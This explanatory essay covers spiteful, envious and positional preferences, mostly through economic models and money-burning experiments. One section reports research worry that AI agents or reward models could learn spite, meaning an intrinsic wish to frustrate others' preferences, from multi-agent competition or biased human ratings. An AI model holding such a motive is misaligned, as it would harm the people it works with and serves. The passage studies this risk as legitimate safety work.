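# Spiteful and positional preferences in people, learned agents and reward models

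## What spite, envy and concern for rank mean

Spite is the desire, for its own sake, for someone else to be worse off. It is one of several motives that involve caring about what others have as well as what one has oneself. Envy is the dislike of having less than someone else. A positional preference is a concern with one's rank or share as well as the amount one has. Someone with this preference values a salary of 50,000 more when colleagues earn 40,000 than when they earn 60,000. Economists study these motives mostly through small games played for money, and biologists study them through the effects of harmful behaviour on survival and reproduction. More recently, some AI researchers have asked whether artificial agents could acquire such motives, either by competing with one another in training or by learning from human judgments.

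### One choice against three people

Suppose someone with 10 units of money can pay 1 unit to destroy 5 units of another person's money. Nobody receives the destroyed money, the two will never deal with each other again, and no one else will hear of it. The other person might have 10, 20 or 4 units, and if they have 4, only those 4 can be destroyed.

A self-interested chooser never pays. Paying leaves 9 instead of 10, and the other person's balance does not enter into it.

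To describe anyone else, economists write the other's money into the chooser's utility, the quantity that the chooser tries to make as large as possible. The simplest way is a single weight:

utility = own + w × other

Levine (1998) built a theory of laboratory games on a function of this kind in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, calling people altruistic if their weight is positive, selfish if it is zero and spiteful if it is negative. Levine also kept the weight between −1 and 1, so that nobody cares more about a stranger's money than about their own. For a chooser with weight w, paying costs 1 and changes the second term by −5w, so it is worth doing when w is below −0.2. Against the person with 4, the threshold is −0.25 because only 4 can be destroyed, unless the rules let the victim fall into debt, in which case it is still −0.2. A chooser with w = −0.3 therefore pays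 in all three cases, whether the target is rich or poor.

A single weight cannot describe someone who minds inequality, since such a person wants the rich to have less and the poor to have more. The usual function for that comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For two people it is

utility = own − alpha × max(other − own, 0) − beta × max(own − other, 0)

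Alpha is how much utility a person loses for each unit they are behind, and beta is how much they lose for each unit they are ahead. With more than two people, the function averages the gaps over the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is at least zero and below 1, and that alpha is at least as large as beta, because being behind generally hurts more than being ahead. A richer person with a beta of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer one.

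The inequity-averse chooser starts 10 behind the person with 20 and, after paying, has 9 and is 6 behind. Utility changes from 10 − 10 × alpha to 9 − 6 × alpha, which is a gain if alpha exceeds 0.25. Paying would turn equality with the person with 10 into a lead of 4, and would widen the lead over the person with 4 from 6 to 9. In both of these cases, paying costs money and, if beta is positive, adds a little discomfort, so the chooser leaves both people alone.

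People who like being ahead for its own sake have a positive alpha and a negative beta. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), call these "competitive preferences". Such a person pays in all three cases if alpha is above 0.25 and beta is below about −0.33.

Concern for rank alone gives another pattern. Someone who cares only about being first, and values it at more than 1 unit, pays to break the tie with the person who has 10. They don't pay in the other two cases, because the person with 20 would still be ahead after losing 5 and the person with 4 is already behind.

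| What the chooser cares about | Other holds 10 | Other holds 20 | Other holds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only (w = 0) | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Equality (alpha above 0.25, beta zero or more) | keeps | pays | keeps |
| The other's loss (w below −0.25) | pays | pays | pays |
| The size of the lead (alpha above 0.25, beta below −0.33) | pays | pays | pays |
| Rank alone | pays | keeps | keeps |

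Two rows of the table are identical because their utility functions are equivalent. If alpha is a positive number k and beta is −k, utility is own + k × (own − other), whoever is ahead. Dividing this by 1 + k doesn't change any choice and gives own + w × other, where w = −k/(1 + k). For example, a k of 0.25 gives a w of −0.2. So, with these weights, a person who wants the largest possible lead and a person who wants the other to have less will make the same decision in every two-person choice over money. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the pair, such as whether the chooser will also pay to harm people they never compare themselves with.

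Fehr and Schmidt granted that people with negative betas "clearly exist", but left them out of their main analysis because such people hardly change the outcome of the games they were modelling. In one of those games, group members may pay into a common pot and afterwards pay to punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that a free-rider in a group of four who must spend 0.5 for each unit destroyed would punish a contributor only if the free-rider's beta were −3 or lower, which they thought implausible. Yet in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) found that defectors impose a considerable amount of punishment on people who cooperated. Something in the earlier calculation is wrong, possibly the averaging of comparisons across the group, since a person who has picked out one rival may not give the other members equal weight.

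In the three cases, envy is alpha without beta. It moves the chooser against only the person with 20, so it is indistinguishable here from a principled dislike of inequality. Philosophers would distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* also separates envy from resentment, which involves a moral complaint against the other person, while envy needs none. Many writers separate invidious envy, which includes a desire that the rival lose the good, from benign envy, which is only a desire to catch up. Some philosophers deny that the benign kind is envy, because they think anyone truly pained by the gap must at some level welcome the rival's loss as well as their own gain. Someone with only benign envy would never pay 1 to destroy 5, so only invidious envy matters for money-burning experiments, which are built on choices like this one.

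### Spite as a motive and spite as an effect

AI researchers have worked with the definition of spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. By this definition, an agent is spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. This covers a general wish to frustrate others, a vengeful wish to harm those who have done wrong, and a wish to harm members of a particular group.

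The words "at least under some conditions" make the definition broad. Under it, a person who is kind to everyone except one neighbouring tribe is spiteful. General spite that does great harm to everyone is, by the Center's account, rare in humans, while the wish to punish wrongdoers is widespread. General spite corresponds to a fixed negative value of w, but for the other forms w must depend on who the other person is or what they have done.

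Vengefulness overlaps with retaliation, which is harm done to someone because they harmed you or broke a norm. People may retaliate because they want the offender to suffer, or because they expect the offender to behave better next time. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts only the first motive as spite. A vengeful agent would keep punishing even after punishment stopped working as a deterrent, unlike an agent that punishes only to deter.

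Biologists define spite by its effect on fitness. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sets out the scheme that William Hamilton developed in the 1960s and 1970s, which sorts behaviour into four classes according to how it affects the fitness of the actor and the recipient. Altruism lowers the actor's fitness and raises the recipient's, selfishness does the reverse, and spite lowers both. Fitness here is an absolute count of offspring over a lifetime, so beating a neighbour is no benefit unless it also leaves the actor with more surviving offspring. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2019) points out that economists use altruism and spite to describe the cause of a behaviour (a positive or negative weight in the utility function), not its consequences.

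The two definitions can classify the same act differently. Some animals hold territories larger than they need, which shuts neighbours out, and several biologists had described this as spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, showed with a mathematical model that the owner's own offspring benefit from the reduced competition, which makes the behaviour selfish regardless of what the animal wanted. A man who burns his rival's barn out of hatred, and prospers because everyone is now afraid of him, is spiteful by the economist's definition but selfish by the biologist's. For AI systems, the definition based on motive is more useful because an artificial agent has no offspring to count, although motive is also harder to observe.

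### The same act from different motives

The same harmful act can come from different motives. The standard illustration is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, with a rejection leaving both at zero. If the sum is 10 and the responder is offered 2, rejecting means giving up 2 to deprive the proposer of 8. An inequity-averse responder rejects if alpha is above one third, a spiteful one if w is below −0.25, and a vengeful one because the offer was an insult. If the players will meet again, a purely selfish responder may also reject to get a better offer next time, which would be instrumental harm, meaning harm done as a means to something else.

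Charness and Rabin thought much of the literature had gone wrong because of this ambiguity. In the games that economists had used to argue for inequity aversion, players could hurt someone only when they also had a reason to retaliate, and the only plausible way to do it reduced inequality. Their own 29 games separated these factors. Participants more often hurt the other player, with no gain to themselves, when doing so increased inequality than when it reduced it. They acknowledge that this comparison has confounds too, but it fits poorly with the idea that people do such harm mostly to reduce inequality. They model retaliation as a drop in the weight a person puts on another's payoff after the other has misbehaved. In terms of the w function, a mildly generous person with w = 0.1 whose weight falls by 0.4 after an insult ends at −0.3. That person will now pay in all three of the opening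 cases if the other person is the offender, but still in none of them if the other is a stranger.

Levine reached a similar conclusion from ultimatum game data. If players put fixed weights on their opponents' payoffs, and those weights were negative enough to explain the rejections, proposers drawn from the same population would demand much more than they do. The model fit better when each player's weight also depended on how spiteful they believed the opponent to be. An experiment by Sally Blount, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss, provides more direct evidence. Some responders rejected unequal offers even when a random device had produced them, but responders held out for significantly more when the proposer had chosen the split.

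Another way to identify the motive is to change what the harm can achieve. Falk and colleagues ran a version of their game in which punishment could no longer change the gap between punisher and punished, as happens when destroying 1 costs 1. Defectors then stopped punishing cooperators, but cooperators spent even more on punishing defectors. The cooperators cannot have been trying to narrow the gap, and the discussion-paper version of the study concludes that their main motive was retaliation, "the desire to harm those who committed unfair acts". The defectors' motive is less clear. That they stopped suggests they wanted to be ahead, but a person who puts an ordinary negative weight w on the other's payoff would also stop, since paying 1 to destroy 1 is worthwhile only if w is below −1.

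People who make the same choice in the same game may still be different kinds of people. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, examined how participants who rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game behaved in other games. Some also paid to punish a norm violator as third parties, and were generous in games with no strategic element. Others did not punish norm violators as third parties, and behaved selfishly in those games.

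Labels in the animal literature need the same caution. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, contrast chimpanzees with capuchin monkeys. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after a theft, while capuchins removed it whenever the partner had more, however the partner had got it. They interpret the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. But an envious capuchin would behave the same way. It would be better evidence of spite if a capuchin removed access to food from a partner who had less.

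### Learned agents and reward models

A learned agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. In reinforcement learning, the most relevant method here, the program acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Multi-agent training places several such learners in one environment, where each one's actions affect the others' rewards.

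Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents to collect apples on a grid, with a reward of 1 for each apple. In one of their games, apples grow back faster where other apples are left standing, so an agent that strips a patch deprives everyone of later harvests. Agents can also fine each other. In some runs, the researchers added the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties to each agent's reward, which they described as simplified models of envy and guilt. These agents dislike being behind by design. An agent rewarded only for its own apples has no such penalty, so if it learns to fine its neighbours, the most likely explanation is that fining them left more apples for itself.

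Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, rely heavily on another source of reward. They show human raters two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and record the answers as preference data. Because raters cannot read everything a language model writes during training, developers use these data to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a score. They adjust the reward model, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, until it tends to give higher scores to the responses that raters chose. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

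The Center on Long-Term Risk lists learning from human preferences as one way an AI system might acquire spite. A preference record usually holds the request, the two responses and the rater's choice between them. A rater comparing two proposals for dividing a bonus might pick the one that gives a well-paid colleague less out of envy, because the split seemed fair, or out of dislike for people in that job. The reward model receives the same record in each case.

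## Experiments in which people pay to destroy others' money

Money-burning experiments put real people in the position of the chooser with 10 units and charge them for destroying someone else's money, whereas surveys about relative income only ask people what they would prefer. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) introduced the game, and economists have since run dozens of these experiments. Most people in the original experiment paid to burn others' money, and much of the later work has tried to find out why.

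### Windfalls and burning in groups of four

Zizzo and Oswald recruited 116 people at Warwick University in the summer of 1998, most of them students, and seated them in groups of four behind screens. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 doblons, an experimental currency worth 0.6 pence each, and could bet any part of them. A bet had a one-in-three chance of winning twice its size; otherwise the player lost it. The bets were fair on average but left some people much richer than others. The two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet also had an advantage, which everyone could see on their screens: they received 130 doblons a round and a gift of 500 at the end. By the time players could burn each other's money, the favoured players held about £11 on average and the others about £6.

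Each player then chose, once and anonymously, how much of each other player's money to destroy. Destroying one doblon cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 doblons, depending on the session. In all, 62.5% of players destroyed some of another player's money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings.

The share of players who burned others' money had no detectable relation to the price, although the researchers had assumed that the highest price, 0.25, would put most people off. The amount burned fell only at that price, where players destroyed 525 doblons on average, compared with 940 at the lower prices. They still spent almost 15% of their own earnings to do so.

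Confusion may explain some of the burning. In about half the sessions, the experimenters explained aloud that nobody could gain by eliminating other people's winnings. Among players whose questionnaires showed that they understood the game, 58% burned with this explanation and 67% without it, but the amounts destroyed were larger with it. Players who expected to lose everything could also burn for free, because the computer raised any negative balance to zero, but burners and non-burners went bankrupt at almost the same rate.

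The weak response to price is odd under any fixed preference over money. For example, a player with two richer players and one poorer player in their group, whose preferences follow the Fehr–Schmidt function with beta at zero, gains from destroying one doblon of a richer player's money at price p if their alpha is above 3p/(1 − 2p). This threshold rises from 0.06 at the lowest price to 1.5 at the highest price, 0.25, so fewer people should burn at the highest price unless almost nobody has an alpha in between. The most likely explanation is that about 30 people at each price were too few to show the effect. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 51 studies of money burning and close variants, and found that people do burn less often when it costs them something.

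Players tended to target the richest. About 81% of the poorer players and 71% of the richer ones burned at least as much from the richest of the other three as from the next richest, and at least as much from that player as from the poorest. Burning at random would also hit the rich harder, because they have more to lose, but the pattern was much weaker when Zizzo and Oswald simulated random burning. Envy and inequity aversion predict the pattern, but a fixed negative weight w on everyone else's money doesn't, because someone with that preference values destroying a doblon equally, whoever loses it.

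### Striking first

A few burners in this experiment look spiteful. Of the favoured players who burned, 15% burned at least as much of the poorer players' money as of the other favoured player's. But favoured players had reason to expect an attack. One wrote afterwards that, following a gift and a lucky run of bets, they knew the others would "fry" them, "So I fried them first". Burning first could not protect this player's money, because all the decisions took effect together, so the player was retaliating in advance for an attack they expected.

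In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, Zizzo (2000) changed one rule to deal with this. Everyone still decided, but the computer then picked one of the four at random and carried out only that person's choices. If your choices count, nobody else's do, so you can't lose money to the others and don't need to guess how much of a victim's money they will destroy.

Of the 71 people who had money to spend, 47.9% still burned others' money. They destroyed 1,099 doblons each on average, compared with 1,282 when every decision counted. The comparison is rough, because the mix of prices differed and Zizzo had improved the instructions. At the 0.25 price the averages were 592 and 835 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Expecting to be burned probably explains some of the original result, but not most of it. The new rule also still allows one kind of retaliation, because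 players can resent what the others would have done given the chance.

Favoured and unfavoured players burned others' money about equally often under this rule, at 47% and 49%. About four in five burners across Zizzo's experiments followed the same pattern of targeting the richest first, and a favoured player usually had another favoured player to target, so the burning by favoured players is not evidence that the rich were spiteful towards the poor.

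Fear matters far more when striking first protects the striker. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, describe a game by Abbink and de Haan in which pairs build up earnings over several rounds, and a player can pay to "deactivate" the other, which wipes out the other's earnings and leaves them unable to strike back. When both players had this power, the destruction rate was 77.8%. When only one had it, nobody used it. In a one-round version, Simunovic and colleagues found rates of about half when both players could strike and 4% when only one could. Most of those who would have struck chose a defence instead when the game offered one. Nearly all the harm in these games was therefore a means of self-protection rather than an end in itself.

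Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, ran an experiment with 300 Czech and Slovak students to separate retaliation from spite and inequity aversion. In the standard part, two partners each held 60 crowns, and each could destroy 30 of the other's for free. The students also said what they would do if they knew their partner had destroyed money, and if they knew their partner had not. In another part, a student with 30 crowns could destroy half of the 60 crowns held by someone in a different session who had no decision to make.

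A spiteful student burns money every time. Inequity-averse students and retaliators both copy their partner's choice, but only the inequity-averse also burn the richer bystander's money. By this test, 45% were retaliators and about as many never burned. Another 6% were inequity-averse, and only 1.7% (five students) were spiteful. The spiteful group includes anyone who just wanted to be ahead.

Most of the retaliators expected others not to burn money and did not burn any themselves. Only 26 students burned money in the standard part, including 15 retaliators and five spiteful students. Two years earlier, Sanjaya (2023) had reviewed 46 studies in *Antisocial behavior in experiments* and named reducing inequity and pure spite as the main motives. If the Czech results hold elsewhere, some of what that literature counts as spite is a response to an expected attack.

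### Envy or desert

Zizzo and Oswald's poorer players seem to have objected more to the gifts their rivals received than to their rivals' wealth. For each extra doblon a rival had received as a gift, they burned about one more doblon of that rival's money, but they reacted much less to betting winnings. Favoured players reacted twice as strongly to winnings as to gifts. Preferences that depend only on final balances cannot explain this, because they treat a doblon the same wherever it came from. But nearly all the rich players were also favoured, so the data cannot cleanly separate dislike of undeserved money from dislike of being poorer.

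*Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021) tested whether people burn others' money because they object to undeserved wealth. Only the poorer person in each pair could burn, so they had no reason to fear being burned themselves. In one condition the computer assigned the money at random, and in the other it depended on how fast people clicked a mouse for a minute. If people objected to undeserved wealth, they should have burned less when the other person had earned the money, but they didn't. With random endowments 32% of 109 people burned, and with earned ones 39% of 75 did, a difference that could be chance. Those who burned also destroyed more when the money was earned, using 6.4 of the 10 available units instead of 3.3.

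Envy fits this better than a principled concern for desert does. People may feel worse about losing after they have tried. But the test is flawed because clicking speed alone did not set the gap. Celse capped the chooser's endowment at €16, while the other person could get €32, to make sure that the chooser was always poorer. A chooser who suspected this could reasonably have thought the gap unfair.

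Staněk and colleagues' results suggest that envy is rarer. At most 10% of their students destroyed the richer bystander's money, although it cost nothing. The difference from Celse's results may be partly because the Czech students had first played a different game, which the researchers included so that burning would not seem to be the point of the session. In Celse's sessions, burning was the only decision participants could make.

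The clearest evidence on deservingness comes from an experiment in which all the victims had the same amount. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, first paid people 20 pence per correct answer to count small pictures in five grids. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right. A second group of 491 adults, chosen to be representative of the United Kingdom, then decided how much of these workers' bonuses to destroy. Each of these adults had 40 tokens worth a penny each, and every token they spent destroyed 5 of the worker's 100 tokens. They made decisions for 13 kinds of worker, and the computer carried out one decision, chosen at random.

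Every worker they judged had a perfect score and a £1 bonus, so envy of the amount cannot explain any difference between workers. The average share of the bonus destroyed was:

| Tasks on which the worker used the model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use observed | 9.7% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| Use reported by the worker | 11.5% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 32.3% |

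Workers who had no access to a model lost 9.8%, the same as those who had access and visibly didn't use it. Workers who only said they hadn't used it lost a little more, presumably because some participants didn't believe them. Participants who rated model users as lazy burned more of the users' money, and those who often used language models themselves increased the penalty less steeply.

People do pay to destroy money they think someone hasn't worked for. It is less certain how steeply the destruction rises with model use. Each participant saw the whole range from zero to five uses and had nothing to do except burn money, which is a strong hint that the answer should depend on use. Niszczota and Grützner checked whether earlier blocks of questions had influenced later ones by analyzing only the first block, and the results held. But a single block about model users already contained all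 six levels of use, so this check doesn't remove the hint.

### Cover, boredom and the experimenter

If windfalls and unequal wealth cause people to burn others' money, the burning should mostly disappear when players start out equal. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tested this in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* with a game they called the joy-of-destruction game. Forty students at Tilburg University played in fixed, anonymous pairs. In each round they rated magazine advertisements for pay, then chose how much of their partner's pay to destroy, up to 80 cents, at no cost to themselves. In the open version, the partner could see what they had done. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so the partner usually couldn't tell who was to blame.

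Participants destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. In the open version, destruction jumped in the final round, when there was no later round in which to retaliate. In the hidden version, students who could expect their partner to have earned more than they had did not destroy more, which counts against envy as the motive. Students also did not destroy more after a round in which they had lost a lot.

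Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to an emotional pleasure in being nasty, but grant that some students may have wanted to be ahead or expected an attack. Because destroying was free, any w below zero would be enough to motivate it. A purely selfish student would be indifferent, and might destroy money out of curiosity.

In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play a single round in which they could pay to destroy their partner's money. According to Jeon and Mago, each unit spent destroyed five, and 25.8% of participants burned money in the hidden version, compared with 10% in the open one. Of those who burned, 56% in the hidden version and 86% in the open version expected their partner to burn too. So about 11% of all participants in the hidden version, and between 1 and 2% in the open one, paid to harm someone they did not expect to harm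 them.

The effect of hiding may not be reliable. Staněk and colleagues tested the same two versions and found no significant difference, although their sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting a difference as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. Across the 95 studies in Karakostas and colleagues' wider analysis, people destroyed less often when other participants could see them, but this result was only marginally significant, and being visible to the victim made no clear difference.

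There is better evidence that people destroy money more often when a group hides their individual choices. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) gave 795 Slovak students the chance to pay €0.50 to destroy €5 of a partner's €10. Each student decided what to do if the partner had chosen not to destroy any money. Among those deciding alone, 4% still destroyed the partner's money. This rose to 13% when three strangers each made a choice and the computer carried out one of them for the group, so nobody would learn whose it was. It was 7% when group members could see each other's choices, and 2% when three people had to talk and agree. The increase when choices were hidden in a group also appeared in a representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults. Some people apparently want to destroy others' money but hold back when they would be clearly responsible.

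Participants may also destroy money out of boredom, because they have come to a laboratory expecting to do something and burning may be the only thing to do. Abbink and Sadrieh had participants rate advertisements partly to guard against this. Jeon and Mago report that Müller and colleagues reduced destruction significantly just by giving participants another activity alongside the game. When Müller and colleagues described the money as the group's common property, destruction fell almost to zero.

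Participants may also burn money because they think the experimenter wants them to. Bauer and colleagues ran a version with 3,349 Slovak adults that added a kind option beside the harmful one and made the partner passive. Destruction was lower overall, and they warn that games where people can only harm may overstate how many want to. An experiment by Vorlaufer with 480 people in rural Namibia, described by Jeon and Mago, is evidence against this explanation. Participants who had to tell the experimenter their decision in person burned least, at 15.8%, compared with 29.8% when they were anonymous only to each other. If they had been burning to please the experimenter, they should have burned more when reporting in person. The experimenter's presence may reduce burning while a lack of kind options increases it, and the limited options seem the more serious problem for estimates of spite.

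### Punishing people who contribute

In money-burning games, the victim has usually done nothing to the burner. In the public goods games with punishment that Fehr and Schmidt modelled, members see what the others gave to a common pot before they punish. The pot grows and is split equally, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor money. Most researchers expected people to punish free-riders.

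Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. Many people also punished those who had contributed generously, and in some places they punished high contributors as much as low ones. Behavior differed greatly between cities. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* lists students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among those who quickly learned to profit from investing together. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial proportion paid to punish people who had been more generous than themselves, even though that generosity had earned the punishers money.

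Some of this may be spite, but much of it could be revenge by free-riders who had lost money to punishment and guessed that the generous members were responsible. Bauer and colleagues cite the same study as showing that some participants harmed people they expected to punish them. Rank may matter too, as it seemed to for the defectors in Falk and colleagues' experiment.

A fixed taste for others' losses would also have to vary enormously between student populations to produce these results. In a commentary reported in National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, Herbert Gintis noted that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment score highly on civil liberties and political rights. China scores poorly on both but also had little antisocial punishment. The pattern suggests that local expectations about strangers and punishment explain much of the variation. Karakostas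 and colleagues left out games that allowed punishment but no counter-punishment, because they could not tell antisocial motives from prosocial ones in them.

### How many people burn without provocation

Across 24,086 participants, Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed others' money in about 30% of the chances they had. This figure is not an estimate of spite, because it includes money destroyed out of envy, fear and revenge and averages over very different games. In vendetta games, for example, people destroyed money in 60% of decisions.

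Better estimates come from people who could not be attacked or did not expect to be. Jeon and Mago compiled the results in the last five rows.

| Experiment | Who could burn, and when | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Staněk and colleagues | Students, free of charge, burning in every situation | 1.7% |
| Bauer and colleagues | Students deciding alone, at a cost, against a partner who had not burned | 4% |
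| Abbink and de Haan | Only one player able to strike, at a cost | 0% |
| Simunovic and colleagues | Only one player able to strike | 4% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | US adults online, free of charge, knowing nothing about the other | 11.5% |
| Kessler and colleagues | Only one player able to burn | 15.5% |
| Prediger and colleagues | Namibian herders who did not expect to be burned, at a cost | 7% on better land, 22% on poorer land |

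The lower figures deserve more trust as estimates of stable spite. Bauer and colleagues told participants that the partner had been peaceful, and 95% of participants answered every comprehension question correctly. Staněk and colleagues counted only people who burned money repeatedly, which screens out whims and mistakes. A single click that costs an online participant nothing could mean very little. But the Namibian figures are a reason not to generalise from European students. The two groups of herders were similar in culture and politics, and Prediger and colleagues attribute the difference in burning to long exposure to scarcity and competition.

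How much people burn also depends on whose money it is. Jeon and Mago describe a study in which adolescents in eastern Slovakia who saw peers act destructively were more than twice as likely to do the same when the victim was from the Roma minority as when the victim shared their own ethnicity. When the peers were peaceful, this discrimination almost vanished. In other studies, Americans burned more of their political opponents' money. A survey of burning against anonymous strangers will miss people who are spiteful only toward a particular group.

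There is less evidence about people who are already ahead. Karakostas and colleagues found that participants who were ahead by luck destroyed money less often than those in equal pairs. The experiment on language-model users gives a rough figure from a general population. Participants received £2.65 in total if they burned nothing, while the workers they judged stood to get £2.00. They still destroyed 9.7% of the bonus of workers who had visibly done the task unaided.

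Niszczota and Grützner don't report the share of people who burned money, but it can be bounded using the averages they do report. The median was zero, so fewer than half burned anything. The mean was 9.7% and the standard deviation 22.9 percentage points, so at least 15% must have burned something, because the share of non-zero answers cannot be smaller than the squared mean divided by the mean of the squared answers. That is high for unprovoked harm by people who were better off. Some of them may have compared only the bonuses, which were 40 pence for them and £1 for the worker. Others may have been careless, since the average score on the comprehension questions was 75%.

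None of these games separates a wish for others to have less from a wish to be ahead of them, but one task that Bauer and colleagues ran comes closer. Their students could destroy a donation to their own university, which was not competing with anyone for money. Between 0.4% and 2% did so, depending on the condition, compared with the 4–13% who burned another person's money unprovoked. Students may like their university more than they like strangers, but the difference suggests that much of even the unprovoked burning depends on having another person to beat.

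## Surveys and field studies of concern for relative position

Concern for rank is hard to observe outside the laboratory because people can rarely change how much others have, as players in a money-burning experiment can. Luttmer (2004) points out in *Neighbors as Negatives* that someone who has to take everyone else's consumption as given will usually behave the same way whether or not they care about relative position. Economists have therefore asked people to choose between imaginary societies, or measured how satisfied people are when those around them earn more.

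### Choosing between two worlds

The best-known question comes from Solnick and Hemenway's *Is More Always Better?* (1998). Respondents choose between a world where they earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000, and one where they earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so choosing the first world, the "positional" answer, means giving up half their income to earn more than others. Solnick and Hemenway put 12 questions of this kind to 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. Harvard Magazine reported that 48% gave the positional answer on income. Concern for position was strongest for attractiveness and a supervisor's praise, and weakest for vacation time.

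People can prefer the positional world for different reasons. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, a person with a beta of zero, who doesn't care about being ahead, chooses it if alpha is above 0.5, because they would be so far behind in the richer world. A person with a fixed weight w on others' income chooses it if w is below about −0.29. A third world in which everyone earns $50,000 would help to distinguish these motives, since anyone who dislikes inequality in both directions would prefer it to the positional world, while anyone with a negative w would prefer the positional world.

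*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany a similar question. The main options were 3,000 euros a month while others get 2,000, and 4,000 euros while others get 6,000. The positional answer costs only a quarter of the higher income here, but others are also less far ahead in the richer world, so the threshold for alpha (with beta at zero) is again 0.5. Of the respondents, 32.8% gave the positional answer. The share may be lower partly because they could also say they had no preference.

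Positional answers were less common for leisure (25.3%) and debt (16.4%). A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the positional world than the one where the child's IQ was higher in absolute terms. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to give positional answers on everything except debt, which suggests that the question measures concern for rank. The evidence is weaker for leisure, where this link disappeared once Behringer and colleagues controlled for other attitudes. People who believe that hard work pays were more likely to choose the positional world for leisure, which had longer working hours.

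Other surveys broadly agree on which goods are positional. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes findings from two. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found in a random sample of Swedes that income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety were not. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found that houses and cars were more positional than vacation and insurance, though vacation and insurance were still considerably positional.

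It is harder to estimate how much people would pay for relative position. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) reports five survey experiments with a total of 4,934 Americans. In the income experiments, respondents chose between options that each specified their own income, the average income in the country, and what other people believed they earned. To discourage answers meant to make the respondent look good, one version asked participants to predict which option most others would choose and paid them if they were right. The answers implied that people would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower the average by 1%. Someone earning $40,000 in a country where that is the average would give up about $66 to lower the average by $400.

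This estimate reflects people's own preferences only if they assume that others share them. When Bottan and colleagues asked people directly about their own preferences, the effect of average income was smaller and could have been due to chance. The average effect also combines opposing preferences. An estimated 58.6% of participants preferred poorer peers and 41.4% preferred richer ones, perhaps because a richer society has better public services.

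Participants seemed to care about rank mostly because of how they appeared to others. They would give up 0.259% of their income to be thought 1% richer, and they valued being ahead without anyone knowing at most 19.3% as much as being seen to be ahead. Some of this concern for appearances may be instrumental, because people who look rich may be treated better.

A more sceptical paper, *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, argues that answers to positional questions depend on the survey's design and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The first point is fair, because Bottan and colleagues' results changed considerably with the wording. The second is too strong, given the earlier work they cite by two members of their team, in which people were more likely to move to areas with lower average incomes.

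### Richer neighbours

Luttmer used a national survey that interviewed about 10,000 Americans in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. He matched their answers to average earnings in their local area, which typically had around 150,000 residents. The main analysis covered people who were married or living with a partner in both waves. They rated their happiness from 1 to 7.

A local boom or a good mayor could affect both an area's earnings and its residents' happiness. Luttmer therefore predicted each area's earnings from its mix of industries and occupations and from pay for those jobs in the rest of the country. Among people with similar incomes and backgrounds, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. In the version of the analysis that best corrects for errors in reported income, a 10% rise in one's own income goes with a gain in happiness of about 0.035 points, and the same rise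 in neighbours' earnings goes with a loss of about 0.027. If everyone's income rises by 10%, the loss offsets about three quarters of the gain.

These are small changes on a seven-point scale, but the effect of neighbours' income is large relative to that of one's own. It was stronger among people who socialised with neighbours at least once a month (a coefficient of −0.314, against −0.121 for the rest), but no stronger among those who often saw friends from elsewhere. Renters and homeowners reacted alike, which counts against housing costs as the explanation. People in richer areas also worried more about paying their bills, so they were probably not just using a stricter definition of "happy".

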